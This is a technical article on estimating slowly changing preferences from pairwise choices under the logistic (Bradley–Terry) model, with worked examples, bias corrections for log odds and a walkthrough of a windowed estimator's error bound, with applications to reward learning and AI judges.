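# Estimating slowly changing utilities from pairwise choices under a logistic model

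## The choice model and what can be estimated from it

Estimating utilities from pairwise choices means working out how much someone values each of several options from a record of which one they picked in each pair. The problem comes up in economics, sports ratings and the training of language models, where people or AI judges compare pairs of answers. It gets harder when the values change while the choices are being recorded.

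Suppose an assistant can answer in two styles, concise and detailed. Each day, one user sees the same answer in both styles and picks the one they prefer. At first, users pick the concise version about 60% of the time. Their taste slowly shifts, and a little over a year later they pick it about 40% of the time. The developer observes only the daily choices, not the underlying taste, and wants to know which style users prefer now and by how much.

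### From utilities to choices

For simplicity, treat the users as a single chooser. The utility u_t(a) is the hidden number that says how much the chooser values option a at time t, on a scale from -1 to 1. The logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, links these numbers to behaviour. It assumes that the chooser picks a over b with probability

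sig((u_t(a) - u_t(b))/τ), where sig(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)).

The function sig is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity τ is the temperature, which sets how noisy the choices are. At τ = 1 the model gives these probabilities:

| Utility difference, u(a) - u(b) | Probability of choosing a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
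| 2 | 0.88 |

Users who pick the concise version 60% of the time value it about 0.4 more than the detailed one. We calculate this difference with the inverse sigmoid, or logit, which is log(p/(1 - p)). For p = 0.6, it is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The fraction p/(1 - p) is the odds, so utility differences (divided by τ) are log odds.

Utility differences add along a chain of options, so the odds multiply. Koyuncu, Nouri and Providence (2026), in *Machine Learning Model for Sparse PCM Completion*, work through a chain of five options in which each beats the next at odds of 3, 5, 2 and 4 to 1. Under the model, the odds that the first option beats the last are 120 to 1, a probability of 99.2%, although nobody compared those two. Real choices may not follow this pattern. The logistic form is an assumption, and every utility estimate from the model depends on it.

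One standard explanation for the randomness in choices is that each option's utility picks up a random error at the moment of choice, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logistic model. The temperature τ then sets the size of the errors. With a utility difference of 0.4, the better option wins 98% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 51% of the time at τ = 10.

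Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* that both very low and very high temperatures are bad for estimation. Near zero temperature, the better option practically always wins, so we can learn the order of the options from the choices but almost nothing about the size of the gap. At very high temperature, the choices are close to coin flips whatever the utilities are.

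AI judges are noisy too, even with their settings held constant. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measures how often rerunning the same judge unchanged flips the winner of a comparison. A single verdict is one draw from a distribution, much like a single human vote.

Liu and colleagues work with a more general version of the model, the Plackett–Luce model, in which the chooser ranks several options at once. With two options it reduces to the formula above. They also distinguish choosers who judge by today's utility, like a customer who arrives, ranks and leaves, from choosers with a memory, who rank options by their average utility so far. The choices of someone with a memory reflect that running average, even if today's utility is quite different. The users in the example choose by today's utility.

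### What the choices leave open

The utilities enter the model only as a difference divided by τ, and this leaves two things undetermined.

The first is scale. A 60% win rate fits a utility difference of 0.4 at τ = 1, 0.2 at τ = 0.5 and 0.8 at τ = 2 equally well. Liu and colleagues assume that τ is known, and their estimation procedure takes it as an input. If the assumed temperature is twice the true one, every estimated utility is twice as large as it should be, unless it reaches the end of the allowed range. The order of the options stays the same, so the error matters less to anyone who only needs to know which option is best. A temperature that changes over time is a bigger problem, because it can look like a change in preferences. If users start clicking carelessly, the win rate moves toward 50%, and the estimated difference shrinks exactly as it would if they had come to like the two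 styles more equally.

The other is the zero point, because adding 0.3 to the utility of both styles changes no choice probability. The usual remedy is to pick one option as the reference and fix its utility at 0. Every other utility is then how much more the chooser values that option than the reference. Koyuncu and colleagues instead make all the scores sum to zero, which treats the options symmetrically but makes each score depend on which other options are in the set. The rest of this discussion uses a reference option, and the scale from -1 to 1 applies once that option's utility is set to 0. With the detailed style as the reference, the concise style starts at 0.4.

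An option's true utility can change even when its estimate is fixed at 0. Suppose the detailed style is fixed at 0, and an update lowers its true utility by 0.2 while the concise style's stays the same. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6, the concise style's win rate rises from 60% to about 65%, and its estimated utility rises by 0.2. An equal improvement in the concise answers would have produced the same data, so comparisons between these two options can't show which one's utility changed.

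This is harmless for choosing between options. Liu and colleagues measure a learner by its regret, the utility it loses compared with always playing the best single option, and regret stays the same if all utilities in a round shift by the same amount. But when the reference option's utility changes, every other option's utility appears to change in the opposite direction, so a stable option makes a better reference than one under active development.

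The ambiguity does matter when someone wants to know whether the answers are any good. On Chatbot Arena, for example, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models, voters can pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

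Under the choice model, both answers lost roughly the same amount of value relative to the voters' standard, so the difference between them stayed about the same. The flat share is also evidence against a rise in temperature, since less attentive voters would have pushed it toward one half. The choice model fits well but not perfectly, because the stronger model's share fell in the first months of the data, when there were few votes. Votes that change to "both are bad" also drop out of the count of winners, which could hide a change if those comparisons differed from the ones that remained. Still, the record of who won in 2024 would not by itself have revealed the change in standards.

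### Slow drift, jumps and fluctuation

The per-round drift of an option is the size of the change in its utility from one round to the next, |u_(t+1)(a) - u_t(a)|. The total variation P_T is the sum of this drift over T rounds. With several options, Liu and colleagues take the Euclidean length of the vector of all options' utility changes in each round and sum those lengths.

Here are three ways the concise style could behave over 401 days, which contain 400 day-to-day changes:

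- **Slow drift.** Its utility falls from 0.4 to -0.4 in equal steps of 0.002 a day. P_T is 0.8.
- **A sudden jump.** It stays at 0.4 for 200 days, drops to -0.4 overnight and stays there. P_T is again 0.8.
- **Fast fluctuation.** It alternates between 0.4 and -0.4 every day. P_T is 320.

Total variation distinguishes the last case from the others, but it does not distinguish a slow drift from a jump. The difference matters when estimating today's utility. Under the slow drift, a choice from 30 days ago comes from a utility only 0.06 away from the current one, so it is nearly as informative as a new choice. On the day after the jump, every choice except the latest comes from a utility 0.8 away from the current one. A month later, every choice from the past month comes from the current utility.

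Fluctuation is the worst case because the old choices never become reliable. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the total variation P_T grows more slowly than the number of rounds in their positive results for choosers who judge by today's utility. The daily alternation violates this assumption because it adds 0.8 to P_T every day.

Slow drift is the natural assumption for human taste. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who wants help with creative writing for a period and later turns to coding. With AI judges, the more obvious danger is a sudden change, because the provider can replace the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges, running each version twice to measure its noise. Turnover in the judge's top 30% of items between versions exceeded that noise by about 12 points for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma.

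A new version of a judge does not always change its accuracy much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that accuracy on LLMBar, a test set of paired answers, rose from 0.463 with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.617 with the 4-billion-parameter one. Successive releases of MiniMax, another family of models, differed by at most 0.022. These figures are averages, so two judges with the same accuracy can still disagree about particular pairs.

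Both patterns appear in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), which put the same questions to several chatbots over about a month. Waiting a month generally changed a chatbot's judgment less than switching to another chatbot did. Mistral was an exception. Its measured drift on presidential actions rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. These were numerical scores, so they don't directly measure win rates, but they suggest that an AI judge can stay fairly stable for weeks and then change suddenly.

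The developer therefore has to decide how far back to look. A handful of recent choices mostly reflects chance, which produces sampling error. Going further back averages out the chance variation but includes choices that users made when they wanted something else, which produces drift error. Under steady drift, looking further back reduces sampling error but increases drift error.

### Why reward learning needs this

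Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models to behave as people want, starts from comparisons like the ones in the example. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model that gives each answer a score, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. Some use an AI judge instead of people.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the fitting step as maximum likelihood estimation of a binary logit, the logistic choice model that economists have long used to study consumer choice. Maximum likelihood selects the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. The survey also warns that if many users are treated as one chooser when groups want different things, the fit implicitly determines how much weight each group gets.

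This fit does not account for when each comparison was made. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to score political texts on qualities such as negativity, and gives each text a single score regardless of when the comparisons took place. Assuming a constant score seems reasonable for a fixed text and a stable question, but it is a much bigger assumption for an assistant that has to please its users over several years.

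In the running example, the concise style wins about half of the 401 comparisons under either the slow drift or the jump, so the usual fit returns a utility of about 0. The developer wrongly concludes that the users don't care about style. They cared at the start, and they care at the end, when the true utility is -0.4. More data of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

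Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, argue that standard preference training methods give old comparisons the same weight as fresh ones, so a real change of mind looks like label noise. They instead let the reward depend on time and give older comparisons less weight. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) raises the same objection within a single long conversation, where what the user wants can shift from one turn to the next. On a longer timescale, *Beyond Static Models* (2026) notes that the traditional pipeline trains once on a static set of preferences and can take in later changes only by running the whole process again.

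A fixed utility is sometimes the right assumption, and Chatbot Arena chose it deliberately. The site first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which update after every game. LMSYS's post announcing the change, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explains that Elo gives recent games more weight because it is designed for players whose performance changes. According to the post, the Bradley–Terry fit that replaced Elo assumes that performance stays the same, so the order of the games does not matter. That suits a language model whose version is frozen, provided voters' relative preferences also stay the same. Judging by Chen and colleagues' figures, those preferences were mostly stable in 2024.

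## Computing the estimate: average the choices, then invert the sigmoid

A fit that weights all comparisons equally can reflect tastes that users no longer have. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using only the most recent m rounds, where m is called the window. When there are fewer than m rankings, they use all of them.

Their estimation procedure, Algorithm 1, takes the rankings in the window and the temperature τ as inputs. It gives the reference option a utility of 0 and treats each of the other options as follows:

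1. Keep the rounds in which the option and the reference option both appear.
2. In each of those rounds, pair every appearance of the option with every appearance of the reference option, and record the fraction of pairings that the option wins.
3. Average these fractions over the rounds kept. The result is the option's win rate.
4. Apply the inverse sigmoid to the win rate and multiply by τ.
5. If the result lies outside the range from -1 to 1, replace it with the nearest end of the range. This is clipping.

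If the option and the reference option never appear together in the window, the estimate is 0.

When a user compares two answers, the fraction in step 2 is simply 1 or 0. Other fractions arise because, in one of Liu and colleagues' settings, the learner draws the options for each round at random and can draw the same one twice. Suppose the assistant also has a bulleted style and shows three randomly drawn answers each day:

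| Round | Ranking, best first | Fraction won by concise against detailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | concise, detailed, bulleted | 1 |
| 2 | bulleted, detailed, concise | 0 |
| 3 | concise, detailed, concise | 0.5 |
| 4 | bulleted, concise, bulleted | not used |
| 5 | concise, bulleted, detailed | 1 |

The four usable rounds give a win rate of 2.5/4, or 0.625. At τ = 1 the estimate is log(0.625/0.375), about 0.51. Round 4 is excluded because it lacks the detailed style, which is the reference option, although it contains information about the other two styles.

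Now suppose, more realistically, that users choose between the concise and detailed styles 400 times at τ = 1 and pick the concise one 240 times. The win rate is 0.60, so the estimate is the 0.405 calculated earlier, and no clipping is needed. If users' tastes did not change over those 400 choices, chance is the only source of error in this estimate of the current utility. The next section gives a guarantee that also covers drift.

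Clipping the estimate has the same effect as clipping the win rate before inverting it. At τ = 1, utilities between -1 and 1 correspond to win rates between 0.269 and 0.731, so 300 wins out of 400 gives an estimate of 1 instead of log(3), about 1.10. If the true utility lies in the allowed range, clipping never moves the estimate farther from it. Clipping also keeps the estimate finite when an option wins or loses every comparison, where the inverse sigmoid is infinite.

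The default of 0 needs more caution, because an option that has never been compared with the reference option gets the same estimate as one that was chosen over it in exactly half of a thousand comparisons. A developer who uses this procedure should therefore store the number of usable rounds next to each estimate.

For a chooser with a memory, the same steps estimate the running average of the utilities.

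### Cutting rankings into pairs

Steps 1 to 3 treat a ranking of several options as if the user had compared each option with the reference option separately. This may not be valid, because adding a third style to the list might change how often the user ranks the concise style above the detailed style.

Under the Plackett–Luce model it makes no difference. The model gives each option a weight, exp(u(a)/τ), and builds the ranking from the top. The chooser picks the first option with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, picks the second from the remaining options in the same way, and continues until none are left. If σ(1), ..., σ(K) are the options from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is a product of K fractions, and the k-th fraction is

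exp(u(σ(k))/τ) / [exp(u(σ(k))/τ) + ... + exp(u(σ(K))/τ)].

We can check the claim by hand for three options. Let the concise, detailed and bulleted styles have weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. At τ = 1 this means utilities of 0.405, 0 and -0.693. The six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| concise, detailed, bulleted | 3/6 × 2/3 | 20/60 |
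| concise, bulleted, detailed | 3/6 × 1/3 | 10/60 |
| detailed, concise, bulleted | 2/6 × 3/4 | 15/60 |
| detailed, bulleted, concise | 2/6 × 1/4 | 5/60 |
| bulleted, concise, detailed | 1/6 × 3/5 | 6/60 |
| bulleted, detailed, concise | 1/6 × 2/5 | 4/60 |

The concise style is ahead of the detailed one in the first, second and fifth rows. The probabilities in those rows add up to 36/60, or 0.6, which equals the probability that users would pick the concise style if they saw only those two styles.

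Liu and colleagues prove the general case, their Lemma D.1, by induction on the number of options. Write A and B for the weights of options a and b, and S for the sum of all the weights. With two options, a comes first with probability A/(A + B) by definition. Now suppose the claim holds for K - 1 options, and add one more. There are three possibilities for first place:

- Option a comes first, with probability A/S. It is then certainly ahead of b.
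- Option b comes first, with probability B/S. Then a is certainly behind.
- Some other option comes first, with probability 1 - (A + B)/S. The remaining K - 1 options follow the same model, so by assumption a is ahead of b with probability A/(A + B).

The total probability that a is ahead is A/S + [1 - (A + B)/S] × A/(A + B). The second term equals A/(A + B) - A/S, so the A/S terms cancel, leaving A/(A + B). This is sig((u(a) - u(b))/τ), the choice probability from the two-option model.

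The Gumbel errors from the previous section give a shorter argument for the same result. If the chooser sorts all the options by their totals, utility plus error, the outcome is a Plackett–Luce ranking, and whether a lands ahead of b depends only on the totals of a and b. The argument fails if a third option changes how much users like the first two, for example by making one of them look like a compromise. The pairs in a long ranking then no longer match separate comparisons.

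The lemma also covers repeated options. If a appears twice and b three times, there are six pairings, and a wins a fraction sig((u(a) - u(b))/τ) of them on average. So the fraction in step 2 is an unbiased estimate of the choice probability in every round, whichever other options are present.

The six pairings in such a round come from one ranking, so they are not independent evidence. Algorithm 1 therefore counts each round once, however many pairings it contains. Some other methods treat all the pairs as independent two-way comparisons. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) reports that such an estimator still works well despite the dependence.

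The better argument for using pairs is that each comparison with the reference option involves only one unknown number, which the inverse sigmoid recovers directly. Liu and colleagues use pairs because the ranking formula is not convex in the utilities. That is a weak reason, since the logarithm of the formula is concave and fitting whole rankings by maximum likelihood is practical. Using only comparisons with the reference option also leaves many pairs unused. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) lists the six pairs in an example ranking of four options. Only three of the six pairs in such a ranking include the reference option.

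Lemma D.1 requires complete rankings. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that extracting every available pair from partial rankings and weighting the pairs equally can leave an error that remains even with infinite data. For example, suppose users in the table of six rankings report only the style they like least. The detailed style comes last with probability 16/60 and the concise style with probability 9/60. Among the reports that name either of these two, the concise style wins 16 out of 25, or 64%, so the estimated utility is 0.575 instead of the correct 0.405. If users report only their favourite style instead, the concise style wins 30 out of 50 and the estimate is correct. A developer who collects partial rankings needs to check which kind they are before splitting them into pairs.

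### Why the averaging comes first

The choices have to be averaged before applying the inverse sigmoid. A single choice has a win rate of either 1 or 0, and the inverse sigmoid of these is plus or minus infinity, so individual choices don't give finite utility estimates to average.

Clipping makes the numbers finite, but the estimate is still wrong. In the example with 400 choices, every win would become 1 and every loss -1. The average of 240 ones and 160 minus ones is 0.2, about half the true utility difference. More data would not help, because this average converges to 2p - 1, where p is the probability of a win, rather than to the log odds.

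Small batches have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the true win probability is 0.9, which corresponds to a utility of 0.88 at τ = 0.4. The option wins every choice in a batch of four with probability 0.9^4, or 66%, and the estimate is then infinite. If we clip each batch's estimate to 1 and average over many batches, the result converges to about 0.78.

Averaging first works better because the observed win rate is an unbiased estimate of the win probability, whatever the number of choices. The bias comes from the inverse sigmoid, which is a curve, so that overestimates and underestimates of the win rate do not cancel after the inversion. The more choices go into the win rate, the less of the curve it wanders over. Bakbergenuly, Kulinskaya and Morgenthaler (2016), in *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables*, give the leading term of the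 bias for the log odds from n independent choices:

bias ≈ (2p - 1) / (2np(1 - p)).

For p = 0.6 and n = 400, this is 0.001, about a hundredth of the typical chance error in the estimate. For p = 0.9 it is 4.4/n, or 0.044 with 100 choices. The formula only makes sense for large n. Strictly speaking, the uncorrected estimate has no expected value, because there is always some chance of winning or losing every comparison, which would make the estimate infinite.

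### The half-count correction

The classical remedy is to add half a win and half a loss to the data before inverting. With w wins in n choices, the corrected log odds are

log((w + 0.5)/(n - w + 0.5)).

*On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias* (Kosmidis, 2009) traces this correction to Haldane (1955) and Anscombe (1956) and gives two reasons for it: the estimate is finite for every possible count, and its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n. With the correction, four wins out of four give log(4.5/0.5), or 2.20. For 240 wins out of 400, the estimate changes only from 0.405 to 0.404, so the correction hardly matters for Algorithm 1 with a window of that size.

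The correction works by pulling the estimate toward 0. On average the pull is about (2p - 1)/(2np(1 - p)), which cancels the leading term of the bias. The smaller terms remain, and with few choices they can be large. The following table gives the average corrected log odds for batches of different sizes, calculated from the exact probabilities of each number of wins:

| Choices per batch | Win probability 0.6 (true log odds 0.405) | Win probability 0.9 (true log odds 2.197) |
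|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.391 | 1.685 |
| 10 | 0.407 | 2.062 |
| 20 | 0.406 | 2.179 |

Near even odds, the correction works well even with four choices. At a win probability of 0.9 it works badly, because the highest value a batch of four can produce is log(9), or 2.197, which happens to be the true value. Every batch with a loss gives a lower value, so the average must be too low. The average is 1.685, which corresponds to winning 84% of the time instead of 90%.

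This may explain why statisticians describe the correction so differently. *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta‐analysis* calls it the least biased estimator of log odds, while *The Effect of Bias, Variance-Estimation, Skewness and Kurtosis of the Empirical Logit* (Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas, 1985) found that it is not always effective at reducing bias. The correction removes the main term of the bias, and whether that is enough depends on the number of choices and how one-sided they are.

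No correction can remove the bias completely while n is fixed, because the log odds are not a polynomial in p, and the expected value of the estimate is always one, whatever value we assign to each possible number of wins. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) makes the same point about estimating log(p).

Kosmidis also points out that adding a constant gives different answers depending on how we divide the data. If we treat the earlier 240 wins out of 400 as one batch, we add half a win and half a loss. If a developer stores them as 100 batches of four and corrects each batch before adding up the counts, the total becomes 290 wins out of 500, and the estimate falls from 0.405 to 0.323. Adding the half counts only once, to the final total, avoids this problem.

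### When inverting batches first is reasonable

Inverting batches separately can make sense when a developer wants to know the average utility over a year rather than the current utility. Suppose the utility was 0.8 for half the year and 0 for the other half, with τ = 0.25. The pooled win rate is about 0.73, which inverts to a utility of 0.25, although the average utility was 0.4. Estimating each half separately and averaging the results gets close to 0.4, provided each half contains many choices.

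The batches have to be large relative to their number. Bakbergenuly and colleagues explain why for meta-analysis, which combines estimates from many studies. Averaging over more studies reduces the random error but not the bias, so the confidence interval shrinks around the wrong value. For a bias proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of each study, they conclude that the number of studies should grow more slowly than the square root of the total sample size. With 400 choices, this suggests fewer than 20 batches of more than 20 choices each. The half-count correction allows smaller batches, especially when win rates are close to one half.

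Weighting the batches also helps. Al-Sarraf and Young, in *Properties of Estimators of Parameters in Logistic Regression Models*, simulated groups of choices whose log odds followed a straight line, much like a utility that drifts steadily. They compared maximum likelihood with a method that first inverts the sigmoid at each group's win rate and then fits the line. This method weights each group in proportion to p(1 - p), where p is its observed win rate, so groups with only wins or only losses get zero weight. In one set-up with 25 choices per group, the mean squared error of the line's starting value was 0.177 for this method and 0.221 for maximum likelihood. With 100 choices per group, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.046 and 0.048. Inverting first is therefore a reasonable method at these batch sizes.

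Correlated choices are a more serious problem. If a holiday or a software fault affects everyone's choices in the same week, that week's batch contains less independent information than its size suggests. According to Bakbergenuly and colleagues, a correlation of ρ between choices in a batch multiplies the leading bias term by 1 + (n - 1)ρ. Their simulations supported this approximation for small correlations in two of the three models of correlated data they tried, but not in the third. With p = 0.9, batches of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the formula raises the bias from 0.044 to 0.26, and the half-count correction reduces it only to about 0.22. Larger batches don't solve this, because the correlated part of the bias does not shrink with n. If different weeks are independent of one another, pooling 20 such batches before inverting reduces the bias to about 0.013 by the same formula.

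Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, avoids the bias altogether by letting the number of choices in a batch vary. The developer records choices until the option has won r times, which takes N₁ choices, then starts afresh and records choices until the option has lost r times, which takes N₂ choices. The estimate of the log odds is H(N₂ - 1) - H(N₁ - 1), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For example, if r = 3, N₁ = 5 and N₂ = 7, the estimate is H(6) - H(4) = 1/5 + 1/6, or about 0.37.

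For any r of at least 2, this estimate is exactly unbiased, so averaging any number of them introduces no bias. But the win probability p has to stay the same throughout, and Mendo's method needs r/(p(1 - p)) choices on average. Under Mendo's bound, keeping the standard error below 0.2 for every win probability takes r = 27, or an average of about 113 choices when p = 0.6 and 300 when p = 0.9. At one choice a day, the users' taste may well have changed before the last required loss is recorded.

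## An error bound with a sampling part and a drift part

In Theorem 6.1, Liu and colleagues prove an error bound for Algorithm 1 that holds even if users' tastes changed within the window. The bound is the sum of a sampling term, which shrinks as the window grows, and a drift term, which can only grow with the window.

### What the theorem states

Let û_t(a) be the estimate that Algorithm 1 gives for option a in round t, using the most recent m rounds. The theorem is about choosers who judge by today's utility. It assumes that each option appears in each round independently with probability at least p. Pick a small number δ, such as 0.05. If mp⁴ is at least 2 log(2/δ), then with probability at least 1 - δ the following holds for every option at once:

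|û_t(a) - u_t(a)| ≤ (C/p) × √(log(4N/δ)/m) + D.

The symbols on the right-hand side are:

- N is the number of options, including the reference option.
- δ is the probability of failure that we are willing to accept. A smaller δ makes the sampling term larger, but only through a logarithm.
- p is 1 if the assistant shows every style every day. If it shows some styles rarely, p is small and the sampling term is large.
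- C is the inversion constant, τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)². It limits how much the inverse sigmoid can magnify an error in the win rate.
- D is the drift term. For each of the m - 1 changes between neighbouring rounds in the window, take the option whose utility moved most, and add up the sizes of those moves.

The total variation P_T uses the Euclidean length of each round's changes, which is never smaller than the largest single change. So D is at most the part of the total variation that falls inside the window.

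Suppose the assistant shows both styles every day, with τ = 1, a window of 400 days and δ = 0.05. The sampling term is then 1.56, which is a poor guarantee. Utilities lie between -1 and 1, so a guess of 0 is never wrong by more than 1. The standard error of the estimate is only about 0.10, and much of the gap between it and the sampling term comes from C, which the next section sharpens. As it stands, the theorem is more useful for showing how the error depends on the window and the drift than for putting error bars on a particular estimate.

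### The proof

The reference option has utility 0 and estimate 0, so it has no error. Take any other option a.

*Step 1: counting the usable rounds.* Algorithm 1 uses only the n rounds in which a and the reference option both appear. If the two options appear independently, a round is usable with probability at least p², so the expected value of n is at least mp². By chance, n could fall below mp², so we need a limit on how far below.

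Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives such a limit. Let X_1, ..., X_n be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most

2 exp(-2nε²).

For a deviation in one direction only, we can drop the factor of 2. The numbers don't need to have the same distribution. *Online Learning with Recency* (2026) states the inequality without this assumption, though some textbook versions include it. We need the more general version because, under drift, a choice from last spring has a different win probability from a choice made today.

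We apply the inequality to the count of usable rounds, where each round contributes 1 if it is usable and 0 otherwise. With probability at least 1 - δ/2, the number of usable rounds n is at least mp² - √(m log(2/δ)/2). The condition on mp⁴ makes the subtracted term at most mp²/2, so n is at least mp²/2.

*Step 2: compare the win rate with the choice probabilities.* In a usable round s, let X_s be the fraction of pairings that a wins against the reference option. By Lemma D.1 from the previous section, its expected value is the choice probability sig(u_s(a)/τ). Let w be the average of the fractions, which is the observed win rate, and let q be the average of the choice probabilities over the same rounds. Hoeffding's inequality says that, except with probability δ/(2N),

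|w - q| ≤ √(log(4N/δ)/(2n)).

For a single comparison with 400 usable rounds and a failure probability of 5%, the limit on this gap is 0.068. If users picked the concise style 60% of the time, the average choice probability over the whole window was between about 0.53 and 0.67. Today's choice probability may be outside that range.

*Step 3: turn the average probability into a utility.* Define the sigmoid-average utility u* by sig(u*/τ) = q. This is the one constant utility that would have given the same expected win rate as the changing utilities in the window. There is exactly one such number, because the sigmoid is continuous and always increasing. We can now split the error:

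|û_t(a) - u_t(a)| ≤ |û_t(a) - u*| + |u* - u_t(a)|.

The error bound has a sampling part, which would vanish with infinitely many choices in each round, and a drift part, which would remain.

Step 4 turns the probability gap into a utility gap. Clipping never moves w farther from q, because q lies inside the allowed range. So sig(û_t(a)/τ) differs from sig(u*/τ) by no more than the gap in step 2.

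If a curve rises by at least a certain slope everywhere, a small vertical gap between two of its points means a small horizontal gap. The slope of sig(u/τ) is sig(u/τ)(1 - sig(u/τ))/τ. Between -1 and 1 it is smallest at the two ends. Liu and colleagues use 1/C as a lower limit for the slope. There is a sign slip in the line where they derive it, but the limit is valid, because the true minimum is larger by a factor of e^(1/τ). Dividing the vertical gap by 1/C gives

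|û_t(a) - u*| ≤ C × √(log(4N/δ)/(2n)).

*Step 5* shows that u* lies between the smallest and largest utilities in the window. This is Lemma D.2, which says that applying the sigmoid to several numbers, averaging the results and applying the inverse sigmoid gives a number between the smallest and largest of the originals. The average lies between the smallest and largest probabilities, and it stays between the corresponding original numbers after the inverse sigmoid is applied, because both functions preserve order.

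Liu and colleagues state the lemma for numbers between -1 and 1, but they apply it to u/τ, which can lie outside this range when τ is below 1. The lemma still applies because its proof works for any real numbers.

Since u* lies between the smallest and largest utilities of option a in the window, it is no farther from today's utility than the farthest of them. The distance between that farthest utility and today's is at most the sum of the sizes of the changes in between, so |u* - u_t(a)| ≤ D.

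*Step 6: combine the options.* Substituting n ≥ mp²/2 into the limit from step 4 gives the sampling term of the theorem, and step 5 gives the drift term. This proves the bound for one option. To cover all options, we add their failure probabilities (a union bound). The win-rate bounds for the N - 1 options fail with a total probability below δ/2.

Liu and colleagues allow a failure probability of δ/2 for the count of a single option, but each option has its own count, so with three or more options these failures could add up to δ or more. We can repair the proof by allowing only δ/(2N) for each count. The condition then becomes mp⁴ ≥ 2 log(2N/δ), and the error bound stays the same. With ten options and δ = 0.05, the shortest permitted window grows by 62%. When every option appears in every round, n equals m, and we don't need the condition.

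### Why the inversion constant does not multiply the drift

Suppose we had skipped u* and compared the average choice probability directly with today's choice probability. The slope of sig(u/τ) is at most 1/(4τ), so drift of size D could change the probability by up to D/(4τ). Converting this back into a utility with the slope limit from step 4 would multiply it by C, making the drift term D × (e^(1/τ) + 1)²/4. This is 3.5 times the theorem's drift term at τ = 1, 18 times at τ = 0.5 and about 770 times at τ = 0.25.

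Going through u* avoids this because the two kinds of error arise at different stages. Sampling error enters after the sigmoid has turned utilities into probabilities, so the inverse sigmoid magnifies it wherever the sigmoid is flat. Drift changes the utilities themselves. The old utilities pass through the sigmoid to give the win rate and then back through its inverse, and Lemma D.2 guarantees that the result stays within their original range.

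The most valuable part of the proof is that a preference that has moved by 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the bound, even at low temperatures, where we may need a great many choices to reduce the sampling error.

### A utility that rises steadily

Suppose the concise style's utility rises in equal steps from 0.2 to 0.6 over 400 rounds, with τ = 1, and the developer estimates it from all 400. The choice probability rises from 0.550 to 0.646 and averages about 0.598, which has an inverse sigmoid of about 0.40. The estimate would scatter around 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.10, while the current utility is 0.60. The lag of about 0.20 is half the drift term D, which is 0.40.

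Under steady drift, the bound is about twice the actual lag because it treats every choice as if it were as old as the oldest one. The choices are spread evenly across the window, so their average utility is halfway between the oldest and the newest. If the utility changes by d in each round, the bound allows a lag of (m - 1)d, and the actual lag is about (m - 1)d/2.

The relation is approximate because the sigmoid is curved. At τ = 1 it is nearly straight between 0.2 and 0.6, and u* is 0.399, almost exactly the midpoint. At τ = 0.1, the same rise takes the choice probability from 0.88 to 0.998. The curve flattens near the top, so the newest utilities raise the win rate less than the oldest ones lower it. This reduces u* to 0.344 and increases the lag to 0.256. If the utility fell from 0.6 to 0.2 instead, u* would be the same and the lag would be 0.144. The drift term is 0.40 whether the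 utility rises or falls.

We can't improve the drift term by simply halving it, because a sudden jump can use up nearly all of it. Take the jump from the first section, where the utility stays at 0.4 for 200 days and then drops to -0.4, and use a window of 100 days with τ = 1:

| Choices made since the drop | u* | Actual drift error | Drift term D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
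| 100 | -0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The error shrinks gradually as new choices replace old ones, but D stays at 0.80 until the jump leaves the window. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, also separate chance fluctuation from bias due to old data. They study values that stay constant between sudden jumps, and note that a windowed average has zero bias once the whole window lies after the last jump.

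Because D adds up every change, it can be much larger than the drift error when a utility fluctuates. If the utility alternates daily between 0.4 and -0.4, D is 79.2 for a window of 100 days, although u* is 0 and the drift error is only 0.4. Step 5 proves a stronger bound than the theorem states. The drift error is at most the distance between today's utility and the utility farthest from it in the window, which is 0.8 here. If a developer has good reason to believe that an option's utility has stayed within a band of width 0.1, they can replace D with 0.1 for that option, however often the utility moved within the band.

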